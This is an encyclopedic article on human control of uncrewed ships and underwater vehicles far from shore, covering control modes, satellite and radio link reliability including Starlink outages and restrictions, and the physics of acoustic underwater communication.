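# Autonomy and continuous human control in uncrewed vessels far from shore

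## Uncrewed vessels and what it means to control them from afar

An uncrewed vessel is a ship, boat or submersible that operates with nobody on board. Uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) travel on the water. Uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) dive and move without a cable, unlike the tethered robots that offshore companies steer from a ship. Oceanographers use uncrewed vessels to measure the sea, survey companies use them to map the seafloor, and navies use them to hunt mines and submarines and, more recently, to carry weapons. A person on land may steer the vessel with a joystick, or software may run it for weeks, but much of real practice falls between the two.

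### From fast boats to gliders

The small surface boats are fast and do not stay out long. Corsair, a 24-foot (7-metre) boat from the US company Saronic, carries about 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles (1,850 km) and exceeds 35 knots, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov (2026). At that speed it would cover its full range in little more than a day. *Unmanned Vessels Proliferate in today's "Hybrid Navy Extravaganza"* (Laursen, 2026) describes a larger, 13-metre craft that can exceed 45 knots.

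Medium vessels are slower but can stay at sea longer. Leidos built Seahawk, a US Navy prototype about 135 feet (41 metres) long, with mechanical and electrical systems designed to run for months without a crew or maintenance, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. In October 2026 a USV of roughly this size sailed into the Pacific with an aircraft carrier's escorts. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that the Navy has not disclosed which vessel it was. The South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the US defence company Anduril launched a larger, 600-ton surface vessel for reconnaissance in November 2026, with sea trials to follow, according to PortNews' *HD Hyundai and US defence firm Anduril launch 600-ton drone ship* (2026).

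Cargo ships are larger still, but so far they keep close to land and usually have people on board. Genbu, a 134.9-metre Japanese vessel with room for 700 standard containers, has served the ports between Kobe and Tokyo since 30 January 2026. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026) rates its navigation as equivalent to "Level 4" on the scale for self-driving cars, which means that the system works without human intervention in a designated area and under certain conditions. Riviera's *ClassNK awards first MASS notation to coastal container ship* (2026) makes clear that Genbu steers itself from berth to berth while a crew monitors it and can take control. The foundation's later notice, *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026), is therefore misleading when it describes such voyages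 as crewless. Norway is at a similar stage. By mid-2026 three cargo ships there shared one chief engineer, who worked ashore, while the navigators and captains still sailed, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*.

Gliders are among the slowest UUVs. They sink and rise by changing their buoyancy, and their wings turn that motion into forward travel. Redwing, a glider that set out in October 2025 to circle the globe, is 8.4 feet (2.6 metres) long and weighs 377 pounds (171 kg), according to WorkBoat's *US researchers launch historic first circumnavigation with autonomous vehicle*. It averages 0.75 knots, well under walking pace, and its designers meant it to stay at sea for a year or two at a time, according to Rutgers University's *In a World First, Autonomous Robot Glider to Circle the Globe*. Large underwater vehicles resemble small submarines.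 Boeing's diesel-electric Orca is 85 feet (26 metres) long, weighs 85 tons and can leave from a pier without a mother ship, ExecutiveGov reports.

Distance from help matters more for control than any of these dimensions. The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland covers 11 nautical miles in about an hour, by Yara's account, so a tug or a boarding party is never far off. Redwing, by contrast, surfaced in the Atlantic on 16 January 2026 and could not dive again, probably because a large animal had struck it and damaged its buoyancy system. It drifted for four months until a sailing research vessel on its way home from Antarctica passed close enough to pick it up, according to Rutgers University's *Redwing recovery*.

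### The control loop

Steering any vessel involves a loop of five steps: sense, send, understand, decide and act. Sensors such as cameras, radar and engine gauges register what is happening, and a link carries the data to wherever the decision is made. A person or a program uses the data to understand the situation and decides what to do, then the rudder and engines carry out the decision. The sensors register the result, and the loop repeats. On a crewed ship, all five steps happen on board. When the person is ashore, the link must carry data from the vessel to shore and commands back.

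Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, trace this path for a cargo ship and a remote operations centre, where people can operate some or all of the ship's functions from a distance. Data pass from the ship through communication software to a display, which the operator uses to form a mental model and make decisions. The researchers sort hazards by whether they arise in the link, the display or the person, and add a fourth category for harm that occurs although no component has broken. For example, an operator may act on old data because the screen gave no adequate warning of its age.

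How much of the loop passes through a person depends on the mode of control:

| Step | Direct remote control | Supervisory control | Autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Vessel's sensors | Vessel's sensors | Vessel's sensors |
| Send | Live sensor data to the person, steering commands back | Status and alarms to the person, goals and corrections back | Nothing while the vessel works alone; reports when a link exists |
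| Understand | Person | Vessel, with a person checking | Vessel |
| Decide | Person, moment by moment | Vessel, within limits a person set and can change | Vessel, under conditions people specified beforehand |
| Act | Vessel, on command | Vessel | Vessel |

When a vessel operates autonomously, people choose the mission and its limits before departure and study the record afterwards, but they are not in the control loop while it runs.

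The NOAA Ocean Exploration Cooperative Institute's *National Ocean Exploration Forum Report*, from a 2024 meeting on remote work at sea, contrasts two cases. Under supervisory control, a USV may follow a pre-planned route while someone ashore watches for a breakdown or an obstacle. A robot taking samples from the seabed may instead need a pilot to work its thrusters and arms in real time, because the goal changes with what the camera shows. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, runs its survey USVs with all the operators on a nearby ship, with the work split between ship and shore, or with everyone in a remote operations centre, which can be a laptop if the vessel needs little attention.

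A single voyage can pass through several modes of control. An international vocabulary for autonomous ships, which Neurohr and colleagues follow, distinguishes monitoring, strategic control (instructions to a whole fleet), tactical control (a change of route or speed that the ship's own system then executes) and direct control. In the table, all but direct control fall under supervisory control. In their example, a ship enters a harbour under its own automation while an operator ashore adjusts its plan and, if the berth proves too awkward, takes over individual functions, which is called an override. The MASS Code, the International Maritime Organization's 2026 safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, has its own definitions.

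Debates about the person's role often distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the vessel may propose an action but can't take it until the person agrees. A human on the loop watches a vessel that decides and acts by itself, and can step in to stop it. Zolich, Palma and colleagues (2018), in *Survey on Communication and Networks for Autonomous Marine Systems*, reproduce a scale from 0 (fully manual) to 6 (fully autonomous and unsupervised). Level 3 has an active human in the loop. Level 4 has a human on the loop, and the system must carry out high-impact decisions in a way that gives operators a chance to intercede.

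The two arrangements are one level apart, and the difference between them is often small while the link works. When the link fails, they have opposite results. If the vessel receives nothing from shore, the action goes ahead with a person on the loop but not with a person in the loop. With a person on the loop, the vessel receives the same silence from a supervisor who is content as from one who lost the picture ten minutes ago.

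### Observing, intervening and being responsible

People who ask for "human control" of a vessel usually want three things. They want someone to observe it, which requires fresh and sufficient data. They want someone able to intervene, which requires that a command arrive in time and that the vessel can still obey it. And they want someone to answer for what the vessel does. In practice, a vessel can have one of these without the others.

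During Redwing's long drift, its team could track it but not steer it. They received satellite positions and worked with ocean modellers to forecast where it would go next, but better communications would not have helped them redirect it because its buoyancy system was damaged. On an ordinary glider dive, by contrast, the pilot can load a new route at the surface, but cannot see the glider following it under water until it comes up again.

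Responsibility for an uncrewed vessel is only loosely tied to observing it or intervening in what it does. The students who followed Redwing from a classroom observed it but were not responsible for its actions. A scientist ashore who can redirect a survey vehicle towards something interesting is not necessarily the person responsible for a collision. A glider's pilot may remain in charge of the mission during hours when the vehicle can't be seen or reached.

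Shipping has tended to combine these demands. In 2018 Zolich and colleagues described a standing requirement that a human operator be responsible for an uncrewed ship and in command of it, and said that this typically made a communication link to an onshore centre critical. Command does require a link if it means ordering each manoeuvre, but the case is weaker for responsibility alone. Someone can answer for the decision to send a vessel out, the limits it sailed under and what it was to do if contact failed, because they settled all of these before it left. Whether that is enough is a legal and ethical question.

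The Norwegian trials show how the demands can fall to different people for the same ship. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that in February 2026 one technician ashore began supervising three vessels at once while bridge teams stayed aboard. The technician could observe all three, but the bridge teams were still best placed to take the wheel. The trial is therefore good evidence that one person can follow several ships, but much weaker evidence that one person could rescue them.

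### Three meanings of "high latency"

Strictly speaking, latency is the time between sending a message and its arrival, and round-trip time also includes the time for the reply. People also use "high latency" loosely to describe two other faults, and fixing one of the three may not fix the others.

A link is slow in the strict sense when its signal takes a long time to arrive, either because it travels a long way, as with a distant satellite, or because it travels through water as sound, which is much slower than radio. Every message arrives late, however short, and more bandwidth does not shorten this delay.

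A narrow link is a different problem, because each bit may arrive promptly but the link carries so few per second that anything large takes a long time to arrive. Zolich and colleagues put the live video for manual remote control of a ship at up to 4 megabits per second. At that rate, one second of video would take 100 seconds to arrive over a link that carries 40 kilobits per second. The solution is to send less data, such as a compressed image or only the position and heading of the object the vessel's software has identified.

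Contact can also break completely, so that no message gets through. Availability measures the share of time for which a link works well enough for its purpose. Some breaks are accidental and others are planned. A vessel with planned breaks has contact windows, which are set periods when it can exchange messages. Redwing surfaced every 8 to 12 hours, travelling about 11 to 17 km between windows at its average speed. A pilot who thought of a correction just after Redwing dived had to wait until it resurfaced to send it, however fast the satellite link was.

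Rutgers University's status page for 12 January 2026 lists the glider's last dive as 16.86 km on a bearing slightly south of west, although the next waypoint lay to the east. Nobody ashore could have known this until the glider was back at the surface. Rutgers explained at the launch that if the glider failed to connect there, it was to keep going.

Direct remote control needs a link with low delay, high bandwidth and no interruptions. Supervisory control can tolerate less bandwidth and some delay, provided the vessel can keep itself safe until the operator's correction arrives. Autonomous operation can work with a link that is available only at intervals.

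### Why distance pulls both ways

The farther a vessel goes and the longer it stays, the more useful autonomy becomes, because there is no crew to tire or relieve and no ship has to wait nearby. Distance and time also make constant supervision harder, because the vessel depends on fewer links, help is days away, and someone has to be on watch at every hour. In October 2026, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's chief of naval operations, contrasted the success of uncrewed systems in Ukraine with the task of crossing 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific, Shephard Media reports. But the claim that "constant human control cannot be done out there" can mean different things. For a UUV at long range, it means that physics prevents such control, since seawater absorbs radio signals and sound carries too little data too slowly. A surface vessel usually has a link, so the claim means either that nobody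 can guarantee the link at every hour or that maintaining it would take so much staff, power and radio emission that the operation would lose the benefits autonomy was meant to bring.

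## Satellite and radio links at the sea surface

A surface vessel can keep an antenna above the water at all times, so it can usually maintain a communication link. The quality of the link depends on what is at the other end, which may be a mast on a nearby hill or a satellite 36,000 km above the equator. Operators choose among four main kinds of link: line-of-sight radio, geostationary satellites, broadband satellites in low orbit, and low-rate satellite messaging.

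### From the coast to the open ocean

The curve of the Earth limits the range of line-of-sight radio, which includes dedicated radio sets and mobile phone networks. By a common rule of thumb, the distance from an antenna to its radio horizon, in kilometres, is 4.1 times the square root of its height in metres, and two antennas can communicate up to the sum of their horizon distances. A mast antenna 100 metres above the sea and a boat's antenna at 4 metres lose contact at about 49 km, and two such boats lose contact at about 16 km. Extra transmitting power helps little beyond the horizon, so engineers try to raise the antennas. *Enabling 5G on the Ocean* (2020) describes a trial near Qingdao in China, where base stations along the coast served an area up to tens of kilometres out, and a project that flew tethered balloons at 120 metres to extend the reach of relays on vessels.

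Within that range the link can be very good. In *FjordLink*, Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel (2025) carried 5G modems and a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite broadband network, on a research vessel for four months. Both links had median round-trip times under 50 milliseconds and mean upload rates above 35 megabits per second. Upload matters more than download because an uncrewed vessel sends video and receives short commands. At 35 megabits per second, a boat could send eight of the 4-megabit video streams mentioned earlier.

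A geostationary satellite circles the equator once a day, in step with the Earth's rotation, so it appears fixed in the sky and can serve a vast area without a break. But it is about 35,800 km up, so a message travels 71,600 km up and down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light (300,000 km per second). A message and its reply therefore take at least 0.48 seconds if the vessel and the ground station are both directly below the satellite, and at least 0.56 seconds if both are at the edge of its view. Equipment and ground networks add to the delay. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan, 2026) reports that cruise lines are now replacing such links because of the delay and because so many passengers share a limited capacity.

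The same geometry puts geostationary satellites below the horizon at latitudes beyond about 81° north or south. At 75°, a satellite is at most 6 degrees above the horizon, low enough for a wave or the vessel's own mast to block the signal.

Low-orbit satellites solve the delay problem by flying much lower. Starlink's are mostly 540 to 570 km up, so a signal takes about 4 milliseconds to go up and back down when a satellite is overhead. But each satellite soon passes out of view, so the network needs thousands of them and has to keep switching the vessel's connection from one to the next. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) reports that Starlink has more than 11,000 satellites.

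Zhao and colleagues measured Starlink connections on two cruise ships, Utopia of the Seas sailing from Florida to the Bahamas in December 2025 and the much smaller Silver Muse in the Adriatic in July 2026. The median round trip from the ship's terminal to the point where Starlink's network joins the internet was between 18 and 21 milliseconds. In its busiest minute, a single terminal uploaded 71 megabits per second on Utopia of the Seas and 52 on Silver Muse. The upload figures depended on how much traffic passengers generated, so the link's capacity may have been higher.

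Both ships stayed fairly close to land. Far from land, a satellite has no ground station within range, so Starlink's newer satellites pass data to one another by laser until it reaches one that can send it down. *Toward EU Sovereignty in Space* (2026), which compares Starlink with a planned European network, credits these laser links with extending coverage to oceans and polar areas. For the open ocean, there are measurements from aircraft. *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (Ullah, Borgianni and colleagues, 2025) reports median speeds of 64 megabits per second down and 24 up for a single device on flights over the Baltic and the Pacific.

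There is less evidence for polar waters. *Near-realtime Earth Observation Via Starlink LEO Satellite Constellation* (2025) calculates that the nearest Starlink satellite is 350 to 550 km from London but 600 to 900 km from Anchorage, Alaska, where the connection is still stable. The extra distance adds only a millisecond or two of delay. The bigger drawback is that fewer satellites are in view, leaving fewer alternatives when something blocks one of them. Anchorage is also five degrees south of the Arctic Circle, so its good connection is weak evidence about a boat among ice at 80° latitude.

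Low-rate messaging is the oldest satellite option for small vehicles. The Iridium network, whose satellites pass close to both poles, covers the whole globe, but Zolich and colleagues described it in 2018 as expensive, energy-intensive and limited in bandwidth. They also report that floats measuring ocean temperature and salinity had to spend 6 to 12 hours at the surface to send their data and fix their position through Argos, an older satellite system.

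A status report is still easy to send, because position, heading, speed and battery charge take up only about 100 bytes. Sending one every minute for a day uses less data than a third of a second of live video.

| Link | Round trip | Data rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-of-sight radio (5G from shore) | Median under 50 ms | Mean upload above 35 Mbit/s | Tens of kilometres from the mast |
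| Geostationary satellite | At least 480 ms | Limited and shared among users | Up to about 81° latitude, less in practice |
| Low-orbit broadband (Starlink) | About 20 ms to the internet, plus the route to the control centre | Upload of 52 to 71 Mbit/s in a terminal's busiest minute | Most oceans; polar waters with fewer satellites in view |
| Low-rate satellite messaging | Varies with the service | Enough for short reports and commands | Global with Iridium, including the poles |

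### What 99.9% availability means

A link with 99% availability is down for about 88 hours a year. At 99.9%, it is down for about 8.8 hours, and at 99.99%, for about 53 minutes.

An availability percentage doesn't show how long each gap lasts. A link that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year, which could be spread over one-second gaps, about 86 a day, or come in a single failure. Software can bridge the short gaps by resending lost messages, but during the long failure the vessel has to operate without human control.

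The cruise ships had the first pattern. Zhao and colleagues counted 364 outages in 132 hours on Silver Muse, or one every 22 minutes, and 44 in 84 hours on Utopia of the Seas. Most lasted a second or less. If every outage on Silver Muse had lasted one second, the total would have been about six minutes, for an availability of 99.92%. That is close to constant contact for watching a vessel. But we can't learn much from two voyages of a few days each about rare, long failures, which matter more for control.

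### What interrupts a link

Many interruptions begin on the vessel itself. Offshore's *Remote subsea operations picking up speed* reports that companies planning to run underwater robots from a control room in Norway found that the connection was affected by waves, reflections from the water, the ship's heading and the shadow its structure casts on the antenna. Most of Silver Muse's 84 outages from a blocked view happened in port at Dubrovnik, where the ship lay beside a bridge. In one of these outages, the terminal tried several satellites in turn, but the link returned only at Starlink's next scheduled handover, which happens every 15 seconds.

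The effect of motion is harder to judge. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025) cites earlier tests in which the connection was very unstable on vehicles moving at 40 to 70 km/h. Connections on ships are better, partly because nothing at sea blocks the sky and partly because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a large cruise ship is a stable platform. A small USV, such as a 7-metre boat, is much less stable in a heavy sea, so its link would probably be worse than the cruise-ship figures suggest. Heavy rain also weakens the high frequencies that broadband satellites use, and it often comes with high waves.

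Congestion affects several vessels at once. Starlink divides the Earth's surface into cells, and the standard terminals in a cell share its capacity. The US Navy ran into a limit of this kind in April 2025, when it tested uncrewed boats and flying drones together in California. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (Marine Link, 2026) describes the Navy's safety report, which Reuters obtained. The testers wrote that relying on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", because controlling many vehicles used so much data. They also reported problems with Silvus radios and a Viasat network system. Two dozen boats that each send one 4-megabit-per-second video stream need 96 megabits per second of upload from the same stretch of sea, more than either cruise ship's terminal carried in its busiest minute.

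An enemy can also jam a link by transmitting noise on its frequency. Jamming works when the noise reaches the receiver more strongly than the signal does. A simple radio antenna picks up signals from all around the horizon, including the jammer's. A Starlink terminal forms a narrow beam towards the sky, so it picks up less noise from a jammer at sea level. Mint's *Ukraine says SpaceX's Starlink curbs without warning hamper drone strikes on Russia* cites this resistance to jamming as one reason Ukraine's forces depend on the network for long-range drones. That experience comes mostly from aircraft over land, and the link can still be jammed. A navy may also break contact on purpose, by ordering a vessel to stay silent so that its transmissions don't reveal it.

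The network itself can also fail. In August 2025, a Starlink outage during US Navy tests off California left two dozen uncrewed boats drifting for almost an hour while their operators could not reach them. The outage followed several weeks of intermittent connection problems whose cause was unclear. Reuters describes it as global, whereas heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* dates it to 18 August and places it in parts of North America. The difference hardly matters for the boats, because they all depended on Starlink.

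A network that failed for only one hour in a year would still have been available almost 99.99% of the time, but that would not have helped the people in charge of the test. If each boat's link had failed for a separate reason, the chance of all two dozen going silent together would have been practically nil. A shared network usually gives each boat a better connection, but when it fails, the operators lose contact with the whole fleet at once. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Reuters that the trade-off was worth making because Starlink is cheap and available everywhere. That may be right for boats that can safely drift for an hour, but it is less convincing for a vessel in a shipping lane.

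### Interruptions by decision

A provider, or a government that controls the service, can also withhold a working link. In the best-known case, in September 2022, Ukraine sent several sea drones, small USVs packed with explosives, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea. Operators steered them over Starlink, but the drones lost the signal near the coast and washed ashore.

At the time of the attack, Starlink coverage around Crimea had never been on, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it. Musk has confirmed that he declined. Early reports on Walter Isaacson's account in his 2023 biography of Musk said that Musk had switched Starlink off in the middle of the attack. Isaacson later corrected this, as Space Daily's *Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk* (2026) recounts. Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026)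 still repeats the claim that SpaceX shut the terminals down midway through the operation.

The drones lost contact in both versions, but the correction matters for voyage planning because operators who know where coverage ends can give a vessel instructions for the area beyond it. They can't do this when someone cuts the link without warning.

Restrictions at sea tightened in the following months. By March 2023 Starlink was blocking terminals over Russian-occupied territory, over water and at speeds above 100 km/h, according to iPress' *Starlink блокує роботу над водою і окупованою територією*, a summary of a report in The Economist. A source in Ukrainian military intelligence provided the detail about water.

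Russia's sea drones are the clearest example of how such a decision can affect a fleet. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off Russia's unauthorised Starlink terminals at Ukraine's request. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, claims that this wrecked a large Russian sea-drone campaign planned for 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia planned major naval counteroffensive against Ukraine in 2026*. Ukrainian officials have an interest in promoting that account. Denis Kanin, who heads Ukraine's sea-drone association, is more cautious and calls the loss of Starlink one key factor among several, Kurir's *GDE SU NESTALE STOTINE RUSKIH POMORSKIH DRONOVA* reports. Ukraine's navy had also become better at finding and destroying the boats. The ban was also incomplete. In June 2026 Ukrainian forces destroyed three Russian sea drones that carried Starlink terminals, according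 to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's sea drones run on smuggled Starlink*.

Ukraine then lost part of its own service. Its forces use Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which SpaceX runs for the US government. On the night of 14 October 2026, connections on moving platforms began to drop at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). A day later the threshold was about 160 km/h. Military Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports that two US officials and a Western official told Reuters the order came from inside the White House, while a senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. Service returned on 24 October. By 12 November Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was again reporting a limit of 161 km/h, in a post that Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou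 cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026) reproduces. At the end of the month, military sources told The Kyiv Independent that the limit remained only over Russian-occupied areas (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*).

There seems to be no public report that sea drones lost contact in this episode. The missions that units described as cancelled or disrupted were flights, mainly by medium-range strike drones and by interceptors, which have to fly fast. The 160 km/h limit (86 knots) is nearly twice the speed of the fastest USV described earlier. On the first night, however, the lowest threshold was 72 km/h (39 knots), which a fast boat could reach, and Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX limits Starlink service for Ukraine's high-speed military drones without prior warning* reports a volunteer's claim of connections dropping at just 60 to 70 km/h. Some boats could therefore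 have been affected, but nobody has shown that they were.

After the Crimea episode, the Pentagon moved part of Ukraine's service onto a government contract so that availability would no longer depend on SpaceX's owner. The 2026 restrictions arose under government control. The contract changed who could cut the link, but the boats and aircraft depended on it as much as before.

### What a second link adds

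In theory, a second link greatly reduces the time a vessel is out of contact. If each link is available 99.9% of the time and the two fail independently, both are down for 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, or about 32 seconds a year, compared with 8.8 hours for a single link.

It is hard to make the links fail independently. If a tenth of each link's lost time has a cause that also takes down the other, such as a storm, a power failure on board or a broken mast, the vessel is out of contact for about 53 minutes a year. That is a hundred times longer than if the links failed independently. Adding more links with the same weakness would barely reduce this time.

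The usefulness of a second link therefore depends on the fault. Utopia of the Seas had at least 11 Starlink terminals, and Zhao and colleagues note that an outage of one terminal need not interrupt a passenger's connection. Extra terminals help when a funnel blocks one antenna's view, but not when the whole network fails or someone restricts it. Adding a different provider protects against those two faults, but not against a storm that disturbs all the antennas at once. In the Navy's April 2025 test series, systems from three suppliers had problems.

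After the restrictions of 2023, Ukrainian drone makers often fitted several communication systems to one craft, at higher cost. The alternatives to Starlink tend to have less bandwidth. TechRadar's *No Starlink, no problem* reports that in November 2026 Russian and Italian media linked Ukrainian aircraft to satellite terminals from the Israeli company HiSky, which reportedly carry less data. Neither Ukraine nor HiSky has confirmed the media reports. If a boat at sea falls back from broadband to satellite messaging, its operators keep supervisory control at best.

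In most waters, low-orbit satellites mean that someone ashore can realistically watch a surface vessel almost all the time, with a delay too short to matter for most decisions. But no one can guarantee contact at any particular hour, because the worst interruptions, though rare, can last an hour or more and may affect every vessel on the network at once.

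## Communication with vehicles under water

An underwater vehicle loses ordinary radio contact every time it dives, unlike a surface vessel, which loses contact when something interrupts its link. To communicate with it while it is submerged, operators have to use sound, run a cable, or keep another vessel nearby. Otherwise, they have to wait until it surfaces.

### Why radio fails in seawater

Salt makes seawater conduct electricity. A radio wave drives currents in the water, and these currents turn the wave's energy into heat. Engineers measure the loss by the skin depth, the distance over which the wave's electric field falls to 37% (1/e) of its strength:

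δ = √(1 / (π μ₀ σ f))

Here f is the frequency in hertz, σ is the conductivity of the water and μ₀ is the constant 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre. *Inductive Tracking Methodology for Wireless Sensors in Photoreactors* puts the average conductivity of seawater at around 4 siemens per metre, which gives a skin depth of about 2.5 metres at 10 kHz and 0.25 metres at 1 MHz. Wi-Fi uses much higher frequencies and fades within a few centimetres, as *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) notes.

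More transmitter power barely extends radio range under water. In *Superlensing enables radio communication and imaging underwater* (2023), Smolyaninov, Balzano and colleagues calculate that raising a transmitter from 1 watt to 1 megawatt adds only six skin depths to its range, or about 1.5 metres at 1 MHz.

Radio waves penetrate deeper into seawater at lower frequencies. Navies send orders to submarines at 3 to 30 kHz, which reaches a depth of a few tens of metres and carries roughly 300 bits per second. The transmitting antennas cover square kilometres of land, so a submarine can't carry one to reply. An uncrewed underwater vehicle could in principle receive an order this way, but it would have no way to confirm over the same link that it had carried out the order.

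Close to the surface, however, electromagnetic signals can travel farther. Smolyaninov and colleagues at the US company Saltenna built antennas that launch a wave along the boundary between water and air. Two submerged divers used them to talk over about 25 metres, or 252 skin depths, in a slightly salty pool. *Electromagnetic signal propagation through lossy media via surface electromagnetic waves* (2024) reports live high-definition video over the same type of link. But the signal has to travel up to the surface and back down, and it weakens exponentially on both legs. The method might therefore suit a vehicle a few metres down, but not one at 300 metres.

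*NemeSys* (Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites a more surprising figure, a range of 730 metres at 36 kilobits per second for a small magnetoelectric antenna. The antenna works at very low frequency, where the skin depth in seawater is less than 5 metres. That range would be about 160 skin depths or more, so it can hardly apply to a direct path through the open sea. It would be more plausible in fresh water, which conducts far less.

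### Sound as the substitute

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, roughly 200,000 times slower than radio through air. A reply from a vehicle 10 km away therefore takes at least 13 seconds to arrive, and at 5 knots the vehicle moves 34 metres in that time.

Seawater absorbs sound as well, and absorbs high frequencies much more than low ones. Thorp's formula, which engineers have used since the 1960s, gives the loss in decibels per kilometre for a frequency f in kilohertz:

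α = 0.11 f² / (1 + f²) + 44 f² / (4100 + f²) + 0.000275 f² + 0.003

The first two terms mainly represent dissolved boric acid and magnesium sulphate, and the third represents the water's viscosity. The loss is about 1.2 decibels per kilometre at 10 kHz and 34 at 100 kHz. Over 10 km, absorption leaves a sixteenth of the sound's power at 10 kHz. At 100 kHz it leaves one part in 10³⁴, which no receiver could detect. The sound also weakens as it spreads out.

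Long range therefore requires low frequencies, which offer little bandwidth for data. A modem working around 10 kHz has a few kilohertz of bandwidth, while one working above 100 kHz can have tens of kilohertz. The ranges below and the rates in the first two rows come from *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024). The absorption figures come from Thorp's formula.

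| Frequency | Absorption per km | Range | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 kHz | 0.07–1.2 dB | Tens to hundreds of km | Tens to hundreds of bit/s |
| 10–100 kHz | 1.2–34 dB | A few km | Kilobits per second |
| Above 100 kHz | More than 34 dB | Tens of metres | Higher still |

In an extreme case, a trial reported in 2001 sent data by sound over 3,250 km, from southern California to Hawaii. The data rate was only 37.5 bits per second, even after the receivers combined the signals from 20 hydrophones, according to *Mean-Field-Type Game Theory with Rosenblatt Noise* (2025). At the speed of sound in water, each message would have taken about 36 minutes to arrive.

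### Echoes, motion and noise

An underwater modem usually receives a message mixed with its echoes, because some of the sound reflects off the surface or the seabed. An echo that travels 15 metres farther than the direct sound arrives 10 milliseconds later. *Transmit Beamforming for High-Rate Underwater Acoustic Communications* (Cuji, Singer and Stojanovic, 2026) uses sea recordings from 2008 in which the transmitter sent 6,510 symbols a second. At that rate, a symbol's 10-millisecond echo overlaps the signal 65 symbols later. The receiver has to estimate the echoes and remove them while waves keep changing their pattern.

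Motion stretches or squeezes an acoustic signal, which is called Doppler shift. The、size of the shift depends on the ratio of the vehicle's speed to the speed of sound. At 3 knots the shift is 0.1%, enough to put the receiver four symbols out of step over a block of 4,000. A radio transmitter would have to move at 300 km per second to cause the same shift. Breaking waves, rain, ships and the vehicle's own propeller add noise. Layers of warmer and colder water bend sound, leaving shadow zones where a receiver picks up little even at short range.

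A transmitter could correct for much of this if it had current information about the water, but feedback from the receiver also travels by sound and may be out of date when it arrives. Cuji and colleagues therefore aim the sound along the steadiest path, whose direction changes slowly. They tested the method on the 2008 recordings and others from 2010, using feedback half a second old in one set and three seconds old in the other, and report zero bit errors in the tested cases. The method needs a transmitting array more than a metre long, which a base station could carry more easily than a small vehicle. It makes a link of 5 to 6.5 kilobits per second more dependable but not much faster.

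### What fits through an acoustic link

Over a link that carries 1 kilobit per second, a 100-kilobyte photograph (800,000 bits) takes more than 13 minutes to send. By then, a vehicle moving at 5 knots would be 2 km from where it took the picture. One second of the 4-megabit-per-second video described earlier would take 67 minutes.

At 1 kilobit per second, a 100-byte status report takes 0.8 seconds to send. Abdullah and colleagues designed a 100-bit command that selects a search pattern and sets values such as speed, depth and radius, and sending it would take 0.1 seconds. This rate is too low for steering by live video at long range, but a person can still check on a vehicle occasionally and give it a new task if it is within acoustic range.

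Compression eases the data-rate limit slightly. In *TriMedium* (2026), a simulated underwater vehicle sent images to shore through a surface gateway and a flying drone. When the vehicle produced a losslessly compressed image every 12 seconds, images arrived faster than the link could send them, so the delay kept growing. *Above and Below* (2026) sends only the features that robots need to build a shared map, instead of whole sonar images. This took an average of 1 to 3.4 kilobits per second in three test environments.

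*AquaScope* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model to compress pictures sent acoustically between mobile devices. That may be good enough for divers, but it is less reassuring for a supervisor who has to decide whether an object on the seabed is a mine, because some of the detail may come from the model rather than the camera.

### Modem trials in 2025 and 2026

Some recent field equipment is no faster than the 1-kilobit link in the example. *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) describes a node, used in lake and coastal trials, that sends 1,000 bits per second over a stable range of up to 5.5 km. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) transmit at 30 watts but send only 100 bits per second, with about 5 seconds between transmissions. *Above and Below* cites commercial modems with rates up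 to 62.5 kilobits per second, but such rates need wide bands at high frequencies, where absorption limits the range.

Progress has also been slow over the longer term. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) reported that acoustic links worked reliably at 2 to 3 kilobits per second over 10 km in the open ocean. Twenty years later, Abdullah and colleagues still gave the typical rate as under 10 kilobits per second.

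An underwater link can fall far short of its specification. In a sea trial off La Spezia, Italy, in November 2025, one vehicle sent 100 packets of 64 bytes to another over about eight and a half minutes (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026, *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*). At 120 metres, 98 packets arrived. In two runs at about 1 km, only 15 and 9 did.

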